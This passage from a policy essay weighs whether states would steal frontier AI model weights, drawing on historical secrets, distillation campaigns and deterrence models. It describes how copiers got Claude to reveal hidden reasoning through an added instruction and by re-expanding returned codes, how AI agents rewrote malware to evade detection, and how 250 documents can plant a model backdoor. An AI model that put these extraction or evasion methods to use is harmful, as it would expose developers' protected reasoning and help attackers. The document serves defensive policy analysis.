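These precautions sometimes failed. *The Colmar Incident*, an NSA article, describes how an American division moving into the French town of Colmar in February 1945 left a truck unguarded in the street overnight. The truck held a SIGABA in a locked safe, with its rotors left in place against the rules. By morning the truck was gone, and German troops were about four miles away. General Eisenhower gave the search top priority. Searchers eventually found the truck's safes in a river, apparently unopened. A farmer had reportedly taken the truck to move his furniture. In China in May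 1944, Americans who wrongly believed that Japanese paratroopers had landed nearby fled without destroying their machines, according to NSA's *A CBI SIGABA Near-Miss* (2018).

In the last months of the war in Europe, the American services feared a compromise and made new rotors for every SIGABA they had. The ability to replace the rotors is a large part of why the secret could survive careless soldiers, because the Americans could lose a machine and still protect the next day's messages.

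### Enigma and Bletchley Park

Erich Huettenhain, a German cipher mathematician, told his captors after the war that nobody could break Enigma if its operators followed instructions. By then the British had been reading Enigma messages for years at their codebreaking centre, Bletchley Park. The owner of a secret may therefore not know that someone has stolen it, so the owner's confidence is weak evidence that the secret is safe. Similarly, an AI developer may have lost its weights even if it has found no sign of an intruder.

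Huettenhain also said that the Germans had not broken Typex, the main British cipher machine. This conflicts with NSA's *SIGABA/ECM* (2021), which describes SIGABA as the only machine system of the war that no enemy broke. But Typex is a weaker counterexample to the strong claim, since the Germans made no great effort to break it. They thought it was at least as secure as Enigma, which they believed to be unbreakable.

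Bletchley Park, a popular example of a big secret that held, had a Soviet agent inside. John Cairncross worked there in 1942 and 1943 and passed decrypted German messages to Moscow. Thousands of people worked there, but the British public learned about the codebreaking only in the 1970s. Someone who looked only at what the public and the German government knew could have counted Bletchley as a success for decades.

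Germany did have some evidence that Enigma had been broken. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER* describes how the Germans found signs in 1939 that Polish codebreakers had been reading it. In 1943, a spy in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading German submarine messages. The Germans changed the machine and the way they used it, and Meyer writes that by 1944 they acted and spoke as if they knew about the codebreaking. This is hard to reconcile with what Huettenhain said, though different parts of the German government may have believed different things.

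### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proved that people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Before 1970, people had assumed that a shared key was necessary. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the question of whether it was necessary came to him in bed one night and that the proof took only a few minutes. In his scheme, the recipient publishes one number that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps secret another that is needed to decrypt it.

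Ellis had shown only that such a system was possible. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical one. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, multiplies them and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes. An ordinary computer would take far too long to work these out from a large enough product. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a different method. These techniques are now known as public-key cryptography.

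The idea stayed secret for about six years, until the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in 1976, and Cocks's method for less than four, until three others described an almost identical one in 1977. After that, GCHQ was hiding only the fact that it had got there first, which it announced in December 1997, 27 years after the discovery. Ellis had partly revealed this in 1982, when he met Diffie and told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

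We also can't be sure that the Soviet Union didn't know. Geoffrey Prime, a Soviet agent, worked at GCHQ from 1968 to 1977. The British prime minister told Parliament that Prime had passed on "a great deal of his knowledge" (Hansard, 1983). Officials reviewed his vetting four times while he was spying and never doubted him. But Prime worked on intercepting other countries' messages, while Ellis's group protected British ones, so he may never have seen the group's papers.

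The case is therefore weak evidence against the strong claim. There is no public evidence that the Soviet Union was looking for the discovery, and a state can't prioritize stealing an idea it has never heard of. Frontier developers, by contrast, publicly advertise their models.

The discovery was also easy to keep to a few people because GCHQ didn't use it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the agency seriously considered using his method but correctly decided it was too expensive at the time.

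Secrecy made the research harder. In *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Campbell quotes a paper in which Williamson admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. A university researcher could have asked any expert in the world. Campbell argues that GCHQ left the idea to stagnate, and reports that an American designer of systems for checking arms control treaties first read about it in *Scientific American*. An AI company that kept its research methods this secret might have similar problems. Locking up a finished weights file hinders research less, because researchers can discuss how a model works without being able to copy it.

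### Stealth aircraft and the internet's root keys

The F-117, an American attack aircraft designed to be hard to detect on radar, first flew in 1981, but the US Air Force did not acknowledge its existence until November 1988. It flew mostly at night, from a remote base in Nevada. Newspapers had written about a secret stealth fighter for years, and a toy company had even sold a model of what it might look like. The Air Force kept the real shape from the public, but we don't know how much of the design the Soviet Union had obtained. The F-117 is therefore better evidence of secrecy from the public than of security against spies.

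A more useful comparison is the private key that protects the internet's naming system, which converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. Since 2010, the organisation that runs the top level of this system has signed its records so that computers can detect forgeries. Anyone who stole the key could forge those signatures.

The organisation keeps copies of the key inside sealed devices at two guarded sites in the United States. The devices can sign records without revealing the key, and RAND wants to adapt similar ones for weights. No employee can use the key alone. Staff normally take the devices out of their safes only about four times a year, for a filmed ceremony that also requires several volunteers from around the world.

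Nobody has reported a theft of the root key, but we don't know whether any state has seriously tried to steal it. A forged signature might be noticed, and to deceive someone with it, a spy would usually also have to interfere with that person's internet traffic. There are often easier ways to spy on people. So the root key shows how an organisation can use a valuable secret without exposing it to its own staff, but it doesn't show that the same precautions would defeat a top-priority operation.

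### Secrets that are hard to use after a theft

A thief may steal a complete set of documents and still be unable to make what they describe. Often the thief lacks tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and can't fully write down. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that tacit knowledge makes advanced weapons very hard to copy, even for a state that is good at espionage.

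They attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with others, and small errors matter much more than they used to. In a modern jet engine, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in a part's size can affect whether the whole system works. The F-4 fighter's software had 1,000 lines of code in 1958, while the F-35's had 5.6 million in 2015.

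To benefit from stolen designs, a state needs an industry advanced enough to use them. It also needs the experience of the people who developed the weapon. That experience is spread across large teams, and most of it isn't in the documents. Gilli and Gilli point out that even very advanced companies sometimes fail to reproduce a product from the original blueprints.

They test the argument on two cases. Before the First World War, Germany quickly caught up with Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*, despite significant obstacles. China has struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, although it could buy technology on a global market and used cyber espionage more than any other country. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission from about 2010 described jet engines as one of the Chinese aviation industry's biggest weaknesses, which forced China to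 import Russian engines for two of its main fighters.

There are only two cases, and Imperial Germany differed from modern China in many ways besides the complexity of the weapons they were copying. Gilli and Gilli also set a high bar by asking whether China could match the best American aircraft. Stolen designs might save a state years of work even if its copy is worse. China has since built its own engines for these fighters, so the difficulty of making them delayed China but didn't stop it.

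Others were more worried about China. Richard Clarke, a former American official, and Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, had warned that cyber espionage could cost the United States its technological advantage. In The Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli replied that Clarke and Alexander "needn't be quite so worried". CNAS (2019), an American think tank, noted that year that the Soviet Union had never matched American military technology but that China might. CNAS wasn't responding to Gilli and Gilli, and its comparison covered China's overall progress, only some of which depends on theft.

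The disagreement most relevant to AI is over whether software spreads faster than industrial technology. Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, whom Gilli and Gilli quote, think computer and software capabilities do, because they need less money and no large factories. Gilli and Gilli reject the general view that modern technology is easy to copy, and they note that software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons. But their evidence is about software that engineers have to write and make work with a particular aircraft.

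Weights are a finished product, unlike the drawings of a jet engine, which a thief still has to turn into an engine. So a state with its own AI industry could probably use a stolen model, even if Gilli and Gilli are completely right about fighters. Their argument applies better to a developer's methods, because a state that wants to train its own successors to the model may need experience that isn't in the weights.

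### How model weights compare

The table lists features that helped to protect these secrets and whether a frontier model's weights have them.

| Feature | Where it helped | Do weights have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few people with access | Public-key cryptography, root key | They could, because most people who use a model don't need to copy the file |
| A small object that fits inside a sealed device | Root key | No, the file is far too large for existing devices of this kind |
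| Rare use | Public-key cryptography, root key | No, unless the developer stops selling access to the model |
| Special hardware | SIGABA, root key | Partly, because a developer can restrict the weights to known machines |
| A secret that the owner can replace | SIGABA | No |
| Skills that aren't in any file | Jet engines | Mostly not for running the model, but more for training the next one |

SIGABA stayed secret even though soldiers and sailors used thousands of the machines around the world for years, so constant use need not expose model weights either. How much a thief gains from one machine matters more than constant use. A stolen SIGABA did not reveal messages without the right settings, which soon changed. But a server running a model has to use the weights themselves, and they remain valuable for as long as the model does.

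Encryption can give stored weights some of SIGABA's protection, because a stolen encrypted file is useless without the key. Changing the key doesn't protect copies already stolen, so the developer must keep the old key secure for as long as the model matters. The weights also have to be decrypted when the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to protect them then, but if it fails, a thief may be able to take the weights without the key.

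Restricting the weights to known machines would make them easier to keep track of. The Americans lost track of a SIGABA cipher machine because they had to take it into a war zone in a truck. A developer can keep its servers in a few guarded buildings, although this gets harder as it uses more cloud companies.

File size is still the weights' only advantage over secrets like the root key or the Microsoft signing key that Chinese hackers obtained. A thief who can read such a key for a moment has all of it, while the much larger weights file takes longer to copy.

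## Whether stealing weights is a state's best route to frontier AI

The sixth premise of the argument for inevitable theft is that a frontier model is valuable enough to justify any effort to steal it. Frontier models are valuable, but a state deciding whether to steal one will also consider what it could get in other ways, such as copying the model's answers, downloading a free model or training its own.

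Stealing a model's weights is worthwhile for a state if the benefit, multiplied by the chance of success, outweighs the money and effort it takes and the risk of getting caught. The benefit is only what the stolen model adds to what the state could have had anyway. If a free model already does most of what the state wants, a stolen one is worth only the difference, however much the developer spent on it.

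### What makes the weights worth stealing

Stealing a model can cost a state much less than training one. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra, while RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for a routine operation by a leading state group. If a stolen copy saved a state $200 million, a $10 million operation would be worth its cost on average if its chance of success exceeded 5%. A top-priority operation could cost up to $1 billion, five times as much as training Gemini Ultra, although a state that already had the tools and teams would pay much less. Newer models probably cost more to train than Gemini Ultra did.

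But states may be limited less by money than by how few top-priority operations they can mount. An attack on an AI company takes the place of one on another target, such as a rival's military command.

Stolen weights also give a state privacy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much a developer can learn about its models' users. One user, who Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The user thought they were using Kimi, the Chinese company Moonshot's model, but Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests to Claude. DeepSeek also secretly forwarded requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. A spy agency that ran stolen weights on its own machines would avoid such leaks and could also train away the model's refusals.

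A free model offers the same privacy as a stolen one. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali, apparently linked to state security, who used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

A state can get full use of an unreleased model only by stealing it or with an insider's help. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, considers this a new motive for theft (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to find out what the model could do.

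That has since become less true. Anthropic now sells Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stronger filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A customer can therefore test much of what Mythos 5 can do, though not most of its hacking skills. Lohn also points out that AI companies hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. Such a list would be very useful to a spy agency, and much easier to steal than the weights because it is small.

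### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese companies have been copying American models on a large scale without taking the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven companies. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

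| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
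| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the figures measure effort rather than how much capability the companies copied. For example, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Still, Anthropic reportedly considers a distillation attack successful with as few as about 10,000 transcripts if they produce a real improvement in skills such as coding or hacking. Every campaign with a figure was well above that volume.

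The companies especially wanted Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because another model trained on it can learn how to solve similar problems. Anthropic hides most of this text. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write its reasoning into the answer. Claude returns a code in place of its hidden reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this code, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

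Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, and SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

Distillation can begin as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's first distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

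Distillation is also cheap. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges used 5,000 tokens, they would have cost less than $4 million in total at RAND's price of about $5 per million tokens, and less than $40 million at ten times that price. Alibaba would still have needed chips to train its own model on the results.

The US government makes similar accusations. The September warning about six Chinese firms came from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development and reduces costs. They consider DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million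 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI had copied reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so the advisory is unreliable on exactly which models DeepSeek copied and when. The main accusation has better support, because Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers, and OpenAI and Google have also complained of Chinese distillation. But all three companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips.

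The agencies also say the campaigns "likely" had "Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. The companies may simply have wanted better products.

China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the accusations groundless and stigmatising and told Washington to stop, according to unwire.hk. The Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported. Neither Mao nor the embassy addressed Anthropic's figures in these statements.

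Another defence of distillation is that everyone does it. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that frontier developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to companies using fake accounts to copy a competitor's model without permission. Lohn was unsure whether even this breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage.

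Distillation, legal or not, makes the weights less worth stealing because it gives China much of the benefit without a break-in. But it can't copy a model the companies can't access, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Safeguards also make distillation harder. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and eventually gave up.

### Seven routes compared

The table compares stealing the weights with six other ways for a state to get frontier AI. Several entries are rough judgements, because there is little public evidence on costs and exposure.

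| Route | What the state gets | Likely cost | Delay | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A complete model, possibly unreleased, that it can run in private | Up to $10 million for a routine operation or $1 billion for a top-priority one | Months or years to prepare, then hours to months to copy the file | Low for a careful thief, but hard to estimate |
| Stealing methods | Ways to improve every later model | Low if an insider helps | Months, because the state still has to train a model | Low |
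| Distillation | Part of a released model's capability | Millions of dollars, plus chips for training | Weeks or months | High on a large scale |
| Open-weight models | A complete but weaker model | Only the chips to run it | None, but the model is months behind the frontier | None |
| Hiring | Skills and experience | Salaries and research budgets | Months or years | Low, and often there is nothing to hide |
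| Paid or disguised access | Use of a released model, with its safeguards | The price of the service | Almost none | High with heavy use |
| Domestic research | Its own models and the ability to build more | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Years to build an industry | None |

The best route depends on what the state wants. An agency that wants help with hacking may only need an account with an AI company. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking spy who used AI throughout an operation against more than 20 organisations, from finding targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a security product detected the spy's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it got through. The spy didn't need the weights for this, but Anthropic could watch the operation and eventually stopped it.

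A state that wants its own AI industry gains more from methods and people than from stolen weights. Lohn says that China has attracted researchers through recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program and pressured others to return. American policies that drove foreign researchers away also helped China. Engineers have tacit knowledge that a weights file doesn't contain. Lohn thinks this knowledge is becoming easier to steal, because companies are writing it down so that AI agents can use it.

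Stealing the weights is therefore clearly the best route only for a state that wants a complete frontier model that it can use in secret or can't get any other way.

### How fast a stolen model loses its value

The benefit of stealing a model depends on how good the state's best alternative is. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so theft would gain any country roughly four months at most.

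Estimates of the lag are somewhat longer for Chinese models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee hearing that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, citing an earlier Epoch AI analysis. Lohn put the gap at about half a year. These figures cover different periods and groups of models, so they don't prove that the gap has shrunk from seven months to four. If the frontier advances by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, as Epoch estimates, a four-month gap equals about five points and a seven-month gap about eight.

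A stolen model stays as it is while the state's other models improve. Suppose those models are *L* months behind the frontier and improve at the same pace, and the state gets the stolen model running *D* months after its release. The stolen model is then *L* − *D* months ahead of the others, and this lead shrinks to nothing over the next *L* − *D* months. If the benefit at each moment is proportional to the lead, the total benefit is proportional to:

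(*L* − *D*)² / 2

With a delay of one month, this gives 6²/2, or 18, for a seven-month lag and 3²/2, or 4.5, for a four-month lag. The theft is worth a quarter as much with the shorter lag. The table sets this smaller benefit to 1 and compares other cases with it.

| Lag of the state's next-best model | Stolen model running after one month | Stolen model running after three months |
|---|---|---|
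| 4 months | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 months | 4 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 13 | 9 |

A developer can therefore make theft much less useful by slowing it down. If the checks that Rinberg and colleagues propose really made copying a two-terabyte file take more than 400 days, the thief would have a model worse than the free models available by then.

The calculation may understate the value of a stolen model. The lag measures average performance, and free models may be further behind in a skill that matters to spies. A thief already inside a developer's network can also take a model before its release. If the developer normally uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the thief's lead grows by three months.

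Even a short lead can have lasting effects. A few months with the best hacking model might get a spy agency into networks where it could stay for years. A state could also combine theft with distillation, using the stolen model to train its own more easily. If it had stolen Claude, for example, it would have the model's full reasoning without needing the tricks that Alibaba and Moonshot used, and nobody could cut off its access.

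A state may have better models than the public knows about. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic suggests that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to China's military and security services. If China has such a model, comparisons of public models exaggerate what it would gain from theft.

### How far a shortage of chips limits the thief

A state needs chips to run a stolen model, and the number depends on how it wants to use the model. These examples use RAND's 2024 price of $5 per million tokens, which may be too low for a current frontier model.

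| Use | Tokens a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hackers, each using 10 million tokens a day | 2 billion | About $4 million |
| 10,000 copies doing AI research, each producing 50 tokens a second | 43 billion | About $79 million |
| 100 million members of the public, each using 20,000 tokens a day | 2 trillion | About $3.7 billion |

Any large state could afford the hackers, and many could afford the research. But these costs apply only if the state can get the chips, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

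The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips, smuggles in others and gets around export controls through cloud services. A spy agency might be reluctant to use foreign cloud services, though, because it would have to put the stolen weights on someone else's machines.

Part of the shortage is China's own choice. Washington loosened its controls in late 2025, but according to Lohn, the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. Lohn thinks China's leaders would rather support domestic chip makers, even if that means shortages for now.

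A chip shortage weakens the case for stealing a model to use across an economy, but it can strengthen the case for stealing one for a small group of spies or weapons designers. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it for a few hundred people, and a thief can skip the training. Distillation doesn't offer the same saving, because a company still has to train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

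### Lohn's case that China is in a different race

Lohn argues that Americans misunderstand China's motives because they assume it shares their goals. In his view, American companies are racing to build AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself, at almost any cost, while China is trying to spread its technology as widely as possible. It offers free models that are good enough for many jobs, which takes customers from American companies and reduces American influence. A state doesn't need the best model to do this.

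Lohn also points out that China's internet controls block American AI services. Its leaders may fear relying on technology that another country could cut off in a crisis, and they may distrust what is inside a foreign model. Lohn cites research showing that someone can plant a hidden trigger in a model with just 250 documents, and notes that code leaked from Anthropic contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A government worried about these risks would hesitate to build its economy on stolen weights.

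This is a good reason to doubt that China would make any effort at all to get a frontier model. The distillation campaigns fit Lohn's account too, because quickly copying products already on sale is a sensible way to make cheap models that are good enough.

But his argument is mostly about industry and political control. A hacking unit could use a stolen model against foreign targets without offering it to the Chinese public, and it would worry less about the model's political views. Lohn concludes that China's incentives are mixed, and that its reasons to steal AI were limited until recently but are growing, mainly because the best models now help with hacking. China's leaders might also change their minds about which race they are in if they came to believe an American company was close to AI that could improve itself.

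### What happens when the other routes close

However, Anthropic warns that its efforts against distillation make the weights a more attractive target. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, stricter checks on customers' identities and fuller records of their activity have the same effect.

The logic is sound, and Anthropic has little to gain from admitting that its defences have this side effect, but the size of the effect is unclear. So far, companies that Anthropic has blocked have usually found an easier way than theft to keep copying models. When it banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved to a second set. Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a rival developer's best model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A state that turned to theft would not show up in these records. But as long as one American developer's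 models are easy to distil, other developers' defences will mostly push copying towards those models rather than towards theft.

That could change if all the leading developers blocked distillation together. The US agencies' advisory recommends that they share information about it and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. Chinese companies would then have to rely more on their own research. Most of them could not carry out a top-priority attack themselves, so a state would have to steal the weights for them and accept the risk that wider use would reveal the theft.

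Better defences against distillation could also slow the free models, since Chinese companies produce the best of them. If their lag doubled from four months to eight, a stolen model with a one-month delay would be worth more than five times as much by the formula above, because (8 − 1)² is 49 and (4 − 1)² is 9. A developer that makes its models harder to distil therefore has more reason to protect their weights too.

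## Whether political costs restrain a state that could steal

The capability claim covers only what a top-tier state could do. Whether the state tries also depends on what it expects to happen if it gets caught. The victim's government might impose sanctions, expel diplomats or hack the state in return, and a state that fears this enough may not try to steal the weights even if its hackers could succeed.

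### The decision as an inequality

Stealing the weights is a better choice for a state than its next-best route, such as distillation, if:

*p*·*V* − *C* − *q*·*R* > *N*

Here *p* is the chance that the theft succeeds, *V* the full value of having the model, *C* the cost of the attempt, *q* the chance that someone blames the state and *R* the penalty if they do. *N* is what the next-best route yields after its own costs. Because *N* already accounts for what the state could have had without the theft, *V* does not subtract it.

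Suppose *V* is 100, *p* is 0.3, *C* is 2, *q* is 0.5 and *R* is 40. An attempt is then worth 30 − 2 − 20, or 8. The state would gain by stealing, but it would gain more from a safer route worth 15, so it doesn't steal. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others fixed, for the state to steal.

| Quantity | In the example | Stealing wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 30% | Above 37% |
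| Value of the model (*V*) | 100 | Above about 123 |
| Cost of the attempt (*C*) | 2 | Never, since even a free attempt is worth only 10 |
| Chance of blame (*q*) | 50% | Below 32.5% |
| Penalty (*R*) | 40 | Below 26 |
| Next-best route (*N*) | 15 | Below 8 |

Several of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty about the real numbers. Better monitoring by the developer makes the theft less likely to succeed and the state more likely to be blamed. If *p* falls to 0.2 and *q* rises to 0.6, the attempt is worth −6.

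The inequality assumes that the state must choose one route. In practice, it could try to steal the weights and distil the model if that fails. The attempt is then worth 8 plus a 70% chance of falling back on the 15, or 18.5 in total, which makes stealing the better choice. Stealing becomes the worse choice again if being blamed also closes the safer route, perhaps because the victim's government cuts off the state's companies from its country's AI models. If blame is equally likely whether or not the theft succeeds, the state can fall back on the safer route only 35% of the time, and the attempt is worth about 13. So a threat to take away the alternative can deter theft even when the threat of ordinary sanctions doesn't.

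Within a state, the spy agency gets the stolen model, while exporters and diplomats bear most of the penalty. An agency that can act without consulting them may take risks that the government as a whole would not.

### Finding the culprit and saying so

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and being willing to name them publicly. Investigators start with what the intruders left behind, such as their code, the servers they used and the hours they worked, and compare it with earlier operations. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or information from a spy in the other government. Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), describe the result as a degree of confidence rather than proof, and argue that it depends partly on how much effort a government puts in.

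Intruders can plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their code resemble North Korea's. More than two years later, the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

A government that has identified the culprit may still keep quiet, because publishing the evidence can reveal how its spies got it and an accusation creates pressure to respond. The chance of blame, *q*, is therefore the product of three chances. If there is a 60% chance that someone notices the theft, a 70% chance that investigators then identify the state and a 50% chance that the government acts on what they find, *q* is only 21%. In the example, that makes the attempt worth 19.6, so the state does better by stealing.

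A state faces no penalty for a theft nobody notices, however harsh the threats were. In the example, an attempt that is certain to go unnoticed is worth 28. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites a report that some insiders at AI companies believe states regularly steal frontier weights. It gives no specific case, but if the insiders are right, the thieves have gone unpunished. A thief can also escape a penalty if the developer keeps quiet, as OpenAI did by not telling the FBI about its 2023 breach.

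Penalties also arrive slowly. The United States formally blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service for the SolarWinds operation in April 2021, four months after FireEye uncovered it and at least 19 months after the break-in. Google discovered Linwei Ding's uploads in December 2023, but the State Department didn't sanction his start-up until 19 October 2026, as The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports. That delay is several times longer than a stolen model would have kept its lead over free ones. A slow penalty can still deter a state that expects it, but it can't undo what the state gained in the meantime.

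### The price of a lost tool or agent

A state also risks losing the tools and agents it used. Once defenders find and patch a zero-day it has used, every other operation that relies on the same flaw may fail. A captured agent can lead investigators to colleagues, payments and methods. These losses mostly occur when someone discovers the operation, so they discourage theft much as a political penalty would, but no government has to decide to impose them.

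The possible loss of hacking tools matters most to a state with other urgent targets. If using the tools on an AI company means giving up 10 in value against a rival's military, *C* rises from 2 to 12 and the attempt in the example is worth −2. A state that can get in with a stolen password or a known flaw risks much less. A developer that forces attackers to use their rarest tools therefore gains some protection, even if those tools would work.

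### The agreement of September 2015

The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking is the best test of whether political costs restrain theft. In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 the American government prepared sanctions over commercial hacking. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security.

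In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), FireEye counted successful break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and found that the number had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. FireEye therefore treated the agreement as one of several causes, along with Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese operations, and American charges and threats of sanctions.

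If Chinese leaders cut back because they feared sanctions, political costs did restrain them, whether or not the agreement itself had any further effect. If Xi mainly wanted to stop officers from hacking for private profit and to bring military hackers under central control, the fall in intrusions had little to do with the United States. The hackers may also have switched to quieter methods, which would have lowered FireEye's count because it included only the intrusions the company detected.

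Some theft continued. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government targeted seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks starting the day after the agreement. Mahmood describes a campaign by Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to steal aviation secrets from the United States and France through recruited employees and hacking. It ran from about 2013 to 2018, so neither the charges of 2014 nor the promise of 2015 stopped it. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021. That was an unusually severe penalty for a serving intelligence officer, but it fell on him rather than on the Chinese state.

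By November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies through the firms that managed their computers. By then the two countries were in a trade war. American tariffs already covered much of what China sold to the United States, so the threat of further economic penalties may have deterred China less.

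The agreement is fair evidence that political pressure can reduce noisy commercial hacking for a couple of years. It is much weaker evidence that such pressure would prevent the theft of weights, because one careful theft from one developer would hardly change a count of break-ins across hundreds of companies. A spy agency that stole a model for its own hackers to use also would not be breaking the agreement.

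### Spying that governments tolerate

American officials reacted mildly when the theft of 21.5 million people's records from the Office of Personnel Management came to light a few months before the agreement. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect but added, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." He said American spies would not have hesitated given the same opportunity. The Obama administration did not formally accuse China or impose sanctions for the theft.

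Officials regarded the records as a legitimate target because one government had taken them from another to help its spies. Punishing China for the theft would have invited China to punish the United States for doing the same. The penalty therefore depended more on the purpose of the theft than on the damage, which was enormous.

Stolen weights could fall on either side of this line. If Chinese intelligence stole a model and gave it to a Chinese company to sell, American officials would call it commercial theft. If Chinese intelligence kept the model for its own analysts and hackers, the case would look more like the personnel records, except that the victim would be a private company. Internal use is also harder to detect, so a state that stole a model for this purpose may be less likely to be caught and have less to fear if it were.

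Governments sometimes punish ordinary espionage. When the United States blamed Russia for SolarWinds, it imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats, though those measures were also a response to Russian interference in elections. A state can't be sure that others will treat a very large theft as normal spying.

### What Washington did about distillation

Distillation is a recent test of how far the United States will go to punish the copying of its AI, although it does not involve stealing weights. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, published before the September advisory, says companies that distil American models face "near-zero expected cost". It recommends first restricting American exports to a company, then limiting its use of American cloud computing, and finally freezing its assets. Each step would come with clear conditions for lifting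 it, since the aim is to change the companies' behaviour.

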